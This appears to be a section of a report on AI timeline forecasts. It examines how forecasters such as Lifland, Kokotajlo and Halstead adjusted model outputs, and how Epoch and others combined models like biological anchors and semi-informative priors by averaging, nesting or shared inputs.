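Davidson adjusted his Monte Carlo results by judgement to account for two things his model leaves out: sudden jumps in AI's abilities and delays in deployment. Sudden jumps would speed up the transition and delays would slow its effects, so the net adjustment could be small even if each factor had a large influence.

Lifland's adjustments of December 2025 are easier to follow, because *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the figures before and after them:

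| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for the same milestone | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

He lengthened the wait until the median date by about a third and until the 90th percentile by about 60%, which widened the distribution as well as shifting it later. He chose later dates mainly because data might run short and the model might contain unknown errors. He had made a similar allowance for errors in April 2025, when the project's previous model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he forecast 2030. By December, he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

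Lifland expects progress after the Automated Coder to be faster than the model predicts, mainly because the model covers only the automation of software research. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with plentiful AI labour will choose research that needs less compute. He thinks allowing for unknown errors would probably lengthen this stage too, but that these omissions matter more.

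Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027*, the scenario he and his colleagues had published in April 2025, but a year or two later. This clashed with the model, and he concluded that his intuition was probably wrong. With his inputs, the model gave 2029 for the Automated Coder. He then added a year, partly because he wanted to be cautious, which to him meant choosing later dates. This moved his forecast further from his intuition. He also widened the distribution, giving a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

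His assumption that AI's time horizon would grow superexponentially mattered much more than that extra year. When he assumed exponential growth instead, the date became 2034, five years later than before. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, gave 2030.

### The AI Futures revisions

The project's forecasts had already changed a great deal before 2026. In single runs with Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the *AI 2027* model to December 2031 in its successor. The developers break down the five years as follows:

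| Change | Approximate delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | Data and judgement |
| A smaller speed-up from partly automated research | 2 years | Model |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Projections of inputs |
| Compute for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year | Model |

The modellers attribute only 0.6 years of the shift in their forecast directly to measured progress that was slower than expected. The largest change corrected the old model's implicit assumption that software improvements never become harder to find. A bug had also inflated the model's estimate of AI's early contribution to research.

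New data played a larger part in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project added METR's newer measurements. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, who had given mid-2032 in December, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also shortened their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. These estimates are judgements informed by the new measurements.

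Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at his new rate, or less if later doublings come faster. So up to about a third of his shift came from his impression of a single AI model.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the model more than the forecast, which became only slightly earlier. They added methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and each of them chose how much weight to give each method. They also included the time it takes to retrain AI after an improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. They then adjusted the output in different ways:

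- Lifland again moved the date later because of possible model errors and data shortages.
- Kokotajlo moved it one month earlier and became slightly more confident.
- Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast with the model, reduced the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

They also clarified that, from August, their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had been assuming there would be none, so the older forecasts may mix the two assumptions. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update had raised the same issue, pointing out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no slowdown would look bad in hindsight.

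The largest revision of the year came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The authors now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the earliest forecast among them had been Kokotajlo's, who gave a 50% chance of one before 2029.

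New evidence prompted this revision, but that evidence includes a lot of judgement. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is about 1.7 times in the central case, and from 1.2 to 2.4 times across that range.

### Whether to adjust

The best argument for adjusting a model's date is that modellers know their models are incomplete. If Lifland expects data shortages that the model can't represent, publishing its date unchanged would mean reporting a date he doesn't believe. The *AI 2027* model also supports making an allowance for errors, since its developers later found mistakes that had made its dates too early.

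Unknown errors can also make a forecast too late. Cotra's 2020 model left out AI's contribution to research and underestimated algorithmic progress, and both errors made her date later. The possibility of unknown errors is a good reason to widen a distribution, but shifting its median also requires an argument that errors in one direction are more likely.

Modellers can also count the same consideration twice when they adjust the output. Halstead worried that AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment might delay the Automated Coder, but noted that the uplift trend should already reflect these problems because they had already reduced uplift. These problems justify a further delay only if they will hold AI back more in future than they have so far. The same applies to Lifland's allowance for data shortages, because the pace of past progress already reflects the effort of obtaining data.

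Kokotajlo's adjustment in August has a similar problem. The AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo took this as further evidence and moved his date a month earlier. But the 75% estimate was based partly on how much AI speeds up software research as a whole, which is closely related to the coding speed-up his model already used to set the compute requirement. Because the adjustment is only a month, this partial overlap has little effect on his date.

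Social pressure can also affect forecasts, and Cotra described two kinds. A large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement, so she had a reason to change her mind slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early. Either pressure could shift a forecaster's dates without the forecaster noticing.

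A critic of the *AI 2027* model thought its developers relied too much on judgement. The developers had used their own forecasts for when AI would reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, instead of extending a curve fitted to past results. One of them replied that modellers should be free to make intuitive adjustments. That seems right, provided readers can see how the adjustments change the output.

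Halstead, for example, adjusted takeoff speed by randomly assigning each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He also gave a 25% chance to a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that take a fixed amount of time. Anyone who disagrees can remove these rules and recalculate. In December, by contrast, Kokotajlo drew his takeoff distribution by eye, so a reader can only accept or reject it as a whole.

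### Could Cotra have chosen her answer?

In the discussion of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a critic suggested that Cotra might have started with a socially acceptable date and built a model to produce it. The argument then turned to whether the model had enough degrees of freedom (choices she could have made differently) to allow this. The critic pointed to her 2022 update, where she found about five ways to bring the date forward without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress, but admitted that this didn't prove a social motive.

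Cotra's conservative and aggressive inputs give medians 50 years apart, so the critic is right that she could have defended almost any date between 2040 and 2090. But any honest forecast about something so uncertain leaves the forecaster this much freedom, so that freedom isn't evidence that she worked backwards from an answer.

A record of whether a modeller chose the inputs before seeing the resulting date would be better evidence. Kokotajlo reports that in August 2026 he guessed his inputs before calculating the results. The authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

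### Which way the adjustments have gone

None of the forecast milestones had arrived by November 2026, so the adjustments can only be compared with what forecasters believed later. By that comparison, most adjustments towards later dates look mistaken. Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than the measurements suggested, and Epoch later estimated much faster progress than either her assumption or those measurements. After her 2022 update, she moved to a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone. Her 2020 model had given only a 9–11% chance of transformative AI by then.

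In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn adjusted the biological anchors model by openly changing its inputs. He said he would have argued for a later date if his disagreements had implied one. In December 2023 he added that even his aggressive scenario had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

In December 2025, Lifland thought that moving the old model's date from December 2028 to 2030 had been correct. But if the November 2026 forecast is right, AI will automate coding before the end of 2027, and the unadjusted date of December 2028 was closer.

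These cases are not independent, because the forecasters know one another and respond to the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people revised their timelines after the METR report, although many others remained sceptical. Opinions can also change without new evidence. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster compared his views with the authors', corrected himself after more thought, and remarked that his views weren't very stable.

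In 2025 the project moved its dates several years later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so a rule such as "always subtract two years" would have failed at least once.

Readers can test a forecast without waiting for AGI by checking whether the forecaster expects to revise the date in a particular direction. A forecaster who does should already have moved it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and would update in one to three months. He said he expected to move his date earlier, so by his own reasoning the median he published that day was too late.

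## Attempts to combine the models

A forecaster who doesn't fully trust any single model can combine several. The simplest way is to average their probabilities for each year. Another is nesting, which means using part of one model, such as its compute requirement, inside another. Both methods produce a new forecast. The forecaster can also run several models on the same inputs and compare the dates, which mainly helps to explain why the existing forecasts differ.

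### Epoch's average of five models

In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) averaged five models for Epoch AI. Eight staff members estimated the probability that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and the average of their estimates became the model's weight. The review appeared before the Direct Approach, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, so of the five models, this report examines only biological anchors in detail.

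| Model | What it extrapolates from | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute requirement and falling costs | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Decades of AI research without success | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Economic doublings between past changes in how the economy grows | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
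| Insights-based model | Rate of major AI discoveries since 1945 | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards scanning and simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Epoch's weighted average | | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

The weighted average has a median of 2089, 37 years later than the median of the model that receives half the total weight. The delay comes from the three models with medians after 2100, mostly from semi-informative priors.

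### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much research people have done and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability of AGI by a given year would be reasonable based on that information alone.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. If each year is a trial for AGI and all N trials so far have failed, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(N + 2). At the end of 2020, after 64 failed years, that chance was 1/66, and the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance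 of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

Davidson therefore sets the chance of success in the first year by judgement. He compares AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build, and with past technologies that transformed work, and chooses 1/300. (Epoch AI's summary gives this input as 4%, which is actually the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) After n failed years the chance is 1/(300 + n), so the probability that AGI has still not arrived m years after 2020 is

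363 / (363 + m)

This gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, an 18% chance by 2100, and a median arrival year of 2383. The tail is long because each further failure lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year.

Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute of the largest training run. These definitions raise the probability of AGI by 2036 to 8% and 15% respectively, because both inputs were growing quickly. His combined estimate gives an initial weight of 30% to each definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, but he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

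### Why the average is so late

The median of the averaged forecast is the year in which the models' weighted probabilities add up to 50%. The three models with medians after 2100 have 47% of the weight but contribute only about 9 percentage points by 2100. The other 41 points must come from biological anchors and whole brain emulation, which have 53% of the weight. That requires their average probability to reach about 77%, and biological anchors reaches 78% only in 2100.

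The models fall into two groups, one centred on the middle of this century and the other spread over hundreds of years. The year 2089 lies between them and isn't a likely date under any of the models. The upper tail of Epoch's average is even odder, with a 10% probability of arrival after 3022.

The result also depends on who chose the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. When applied to the table, the first person's weights give a probability of 41% by 2050 and 69% by 2100, while the second's give 16% and 33%.

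### Two ways to average

Epoch used a linear average, which multiplies each model's probability by its weight and adds up the results:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and this method multiplies the odds together after raising each to the power of its weight:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂ × …

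For 2050, the linear average of the table's figures is

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 ≈ 29%

The geometric mean of the odds is about 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. The first two columns below are calculated from Epoch's table, and the third is Epoch's published result.

| Year | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds | Epoch's published average |
|---|---|---|---|
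| 2030 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| 2050 | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| 2100 | 51% | 51% | 54% |

Epoch's 27% differs from 29% because Epoch averaged fitted curves instead of the figures in the table. According to the appendix of its review, each curve is a gamma distribution fitted to one model's known points. The fit isn't exact. For biological anchors, a rough reconstruction gives 12%, 43% and 82% for the three years instead of 8%, 47% and 78%. Using those values in the linear average gives 8%, 27% and 53%, very close to Epoch's published figures. A gamma curve also approaches 100%, so it can't represent Davidson's 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

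At these three dates, the weights affect the results more than the averaging method does, although Epoch AI warns that its results are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method. Switching from one staff member's weights to the other's changes the probability for 2050 by 25 percentage points, compared with 5 for switching methods.

The linear average and the geometric mean of odds differ most when one model is very confident. If one model gives a 50% chance and the other gives one in a million, the linear average is 25% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%. The lower figure is sensible if the confident model includes information the other lacks, but not if the confident model may simply be wrong. On 856 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean had a slightly lower average squared error than the linear average, 0.116 against 0.122.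 Those were people's forecasts on settled questions, so they provide little evidence about how to combine five models of the next century.

### Whether the models are rivals

Epoch argues for the linear average on the grounds that each model starts from different assumptions. The probability of transformative AI is then a weighted sum of the models' probabilities, where each weight is the chance that the model's assumptions are right. This is correct if exactly one model's assumptions hold. If none do, the sum omits that possibility, and if several do, it wrongly treats them as mutually exclusive.

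Whole brain emulation doesn't fit this description, as a reader of the review noticed. It is another route to advanced AI, and it could succeed even if Cotra's assumptions are correct. Suppose large training runs have a 47% chance of producing transformative AI by 2050 and brain emulation, independently, has a 25% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 60%, yet any average of the two is below 47%. Averaging therefore makes the forecast later, even though an additional route can't delay AI. The error is small here because brain emulation has a weight of only 0.03.

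Semi-informative priors raise a more important problem because they carry more weight. Davidson designed the method to produce a prior, a starting probability that a forecaster updates on further evidence. He deliberately left out what AI systems can already do and how much compute they might need. Someone who accepts Cotra's evidence on those matters should use it to update the prior. Averaging the prior back in afterwards partly undoes that update.

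The best defence of the average is that Cotra's model might be badly wrong. A forecaster who thinks so has good reason to keep some weight on a method that doesn't depend on it. Giving 47% of the weight to the three slowest models was defensible in 2023, but it is much harder to defend now that AI does a noticeable share of AI research. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that the method's near-term probabilities were probably too high because it ignored how far existing systems were from AGI. By 2026, ignoring the state of AI probably makes those probabilities too low.

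Davidson's report handles weights better than Epoch's average, which keeps them fixed. He starts with weights on several versions of his method, then adjusts them according to how well each version predicted that nobody would build AGI by 2020, so a version that expected AGI by then loses weight.

Applying his procedure to Epoch's table would be of limited help. If no transformative AI arrived by 2030, the weight on biological anchors would fall only from 0.50 to 0.49, since every model gave arrival by then a low probability. If it did arrive, the weight would rise to 0.63. Earlier signs, such as the share of research that AI can automate, would distinguish the models sooner, but the slow models make no predictions about these signs.

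### Models that share a requirement

Averaging is also misleading when two models rely on the same evidence. For example, Davidson took the distribution for the compute requirement in his Full Takeoff Model from Cotra. The Full Takeoff Model's results imply about a 60% probability of AGI by 2050.

If Epoch had added it as a sixth model with the same weight as biological anchors, then scaled all the weights down to fit, the linear average for 2050 would have risen from 29% to 39%. If the two models had instead split the original weight of 0.50, the average would have risen only to 32%. Most of the increase in the first case comes from counting Cotra's compute requirement twice, which gives the two models two thirds of the total weight without any new evidence about how much compute AGI needs.

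Standard statistics gives a measure of this double counting. If n models are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Two models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.1 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of an event that hasn't happened, but the correlation between these two models is surely high. If the shared requirement is too high, both dates are too late by similar amounts, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

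The same problem arises when someone combines models with personal forecasts. Epoch separately averaged five personal forecasts, including ones from Metaculus, Cotra herself, and Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters. It used the geometric mean of odds because each forecaster had presumably considered all the evidence. The resulting median was 2045, with a 57% probability of arrival by 2050.

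A commenter averaged the medians of 2089 and 2045 to get 2067, but this would count several of the models twice. Cotra's forecast updated her own model, and Karnofsky's drew on both her model and Davidson's. Epoch saw the models as a way to form initial views and the personal forecasts as conclusions reached after weighing everything, so the forecasts may already include the models' results.

### Averages over different events

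An average of probabilities has a clear meaning only if they all refer to the same event, and the ones Epoch averaged don't. Cotra forecasts when transformative AI becomes affordable to train. Davidson's prior is for AGI that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as cheaply as a person. The emulation model forecasts when people could simulate a brain, and the phase-transition model forecasts a new kind of economic growth, which AI may or may not cause. Epoch acknowledged the mismatch and told readers to treat the results with extra caution.

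The effect of one of these differences can be estimated. Using Davidson's conversion to restate Cotra's forecast as one for AGI moves it two to four years later, which lowers her 47% probability for 2050 by 2 to 8 percentage points. If her model had half the weight, Epoch's average would fall by 1 to 4 points, about as much as it varies with the choice of averaging method.

The slow models can't be converted in this way because they have no compute requirement to adjust. According to Epoch AI, one weakness of semi-informative priors is that small changes in the definition of AGI hardly affect the result. Averaging the models keeps each one's full range of uncertainty but loses the reasons behind the probabilities, so the result can't be corrected for a different milestone.

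### Putting one model inside another

Nesting avoids some of these problems by combining the models before they produce dates. Each simulated future in the Full Takeoff Model has one compute requirement, drawn from Cotra's adjusted distribution, and one growth path, and the two can affect each other.

Combining the models matters most when the compute requirement for AGI is low. In that case, when AI starts to automate work, developers are using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they have more room to raise that share quickly. The gap between partly capable AI and AGI is also likely to be smaller. Davidson's simulations include both effects, which speed up takeoff. Averaging Cotra's dates with those from a separate growth model would miss them.

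A forecaster can nest any other requirement in the same way. Epoch AI's website for the model lets users enter their own inputs. One reader entered Barnett's range from the Direct Approach, 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, and got dates from 2029 to 2044. The reader argued that the valuable part of biological anchors was the division into hardware prices, spending, algorithms and a requirement, and that the requirement could come from any source.

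The same reader then doubled the returns to software research, and the range became 2027 to 2033. Changing this one input of the surrounding model moved the late end 11 years earlier, with Barnett's requirement unchanged. The main drawback of nesting is that the result depends on the structure and other inputs of the surrounding model but doesn't account for the chance that this model is wrong. Davidson's dates, for instance, give no weight to Cotra's views on growth.

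Nesting can also introduce errors when the two models use different units or definitions. For example, GATE uses Cotra's requirement, apparently without converting it to 2025 algorithms. Averaging the models' finished forecasts would have avoided that mistake.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update combined averaging with nesting by weighting three ways of setting the requirement inside a single model. All three lead to the same milestone, so the update didn't have to average over different events. Its results still depend on a single account of how AI speeds up research.

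### Running several models on the same inputs

When two models use the same growth rates and the same requirement, any remaining difference in their dates comes from their structure. Using shared inputs is therefore the most informative of the three methods for explaining why forecasts disagree, although it doesn't show which date to believe.

Published comparisons have only partly traced the differences between forecasts to the models' inputs. When Barnett gave his own distribution for the compute requirement, a commenter compared it with the aggressive run of the Full Takeoff Model, whose median requirement is about one order of magnitude lower. That run gives roughly a 28% chance of full automation before 2030, while Barnett's forecast for transformative AI was 2%. The difference in requirements is far too small to explain this gap. Most of it must come from growth, feedback or judgement,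 which averaging the two forecasts to get 15% would not have shown.

The average of Cotra's and Davidson's original dates falls in the 2040s, but Crox's re-run with newer growth rates moves both models' dates to the mid-2030s. Averaging can't correct an error that both models make in the same direction.

A 2024 survey of timeline forecasts compared biological anchors with the Direct Approach qualitatively. The two models estimate the compute required by very different methods, but their dates at the time were less than 20 years apart. The survey called this notable because some sceptics expected AI to take centuries.

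But it also gave reasons for doubt. Both models assume that larger training runs will eventually be enough, and they project the growth of compute in much the same way, so part of their agreement comes from shared assumptions. Forecasters may also copy one another, which would make each new forecast weaker evidence than it appears. More than a third of the medians in the survey fell 20 to 40 years after the forecast, a range that people have wrongly predicted for decades.

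The survey did not calculate a combined date. Its sources defined advanced AI differently and gave probabilities for different years, and some gave none. It recommended planning for several scenarios instead of relying on any one forecast.

A comparison can use the same spending, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and compute requirement in each model, but the models don't all have the same inputs. Cotra's model has no input for the returns to software research, and Davidson's has none for the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Inputs that only one model uses must stay at values chosen by judgement, and these include most of the inputs that determine how much AI speeds up its own development.
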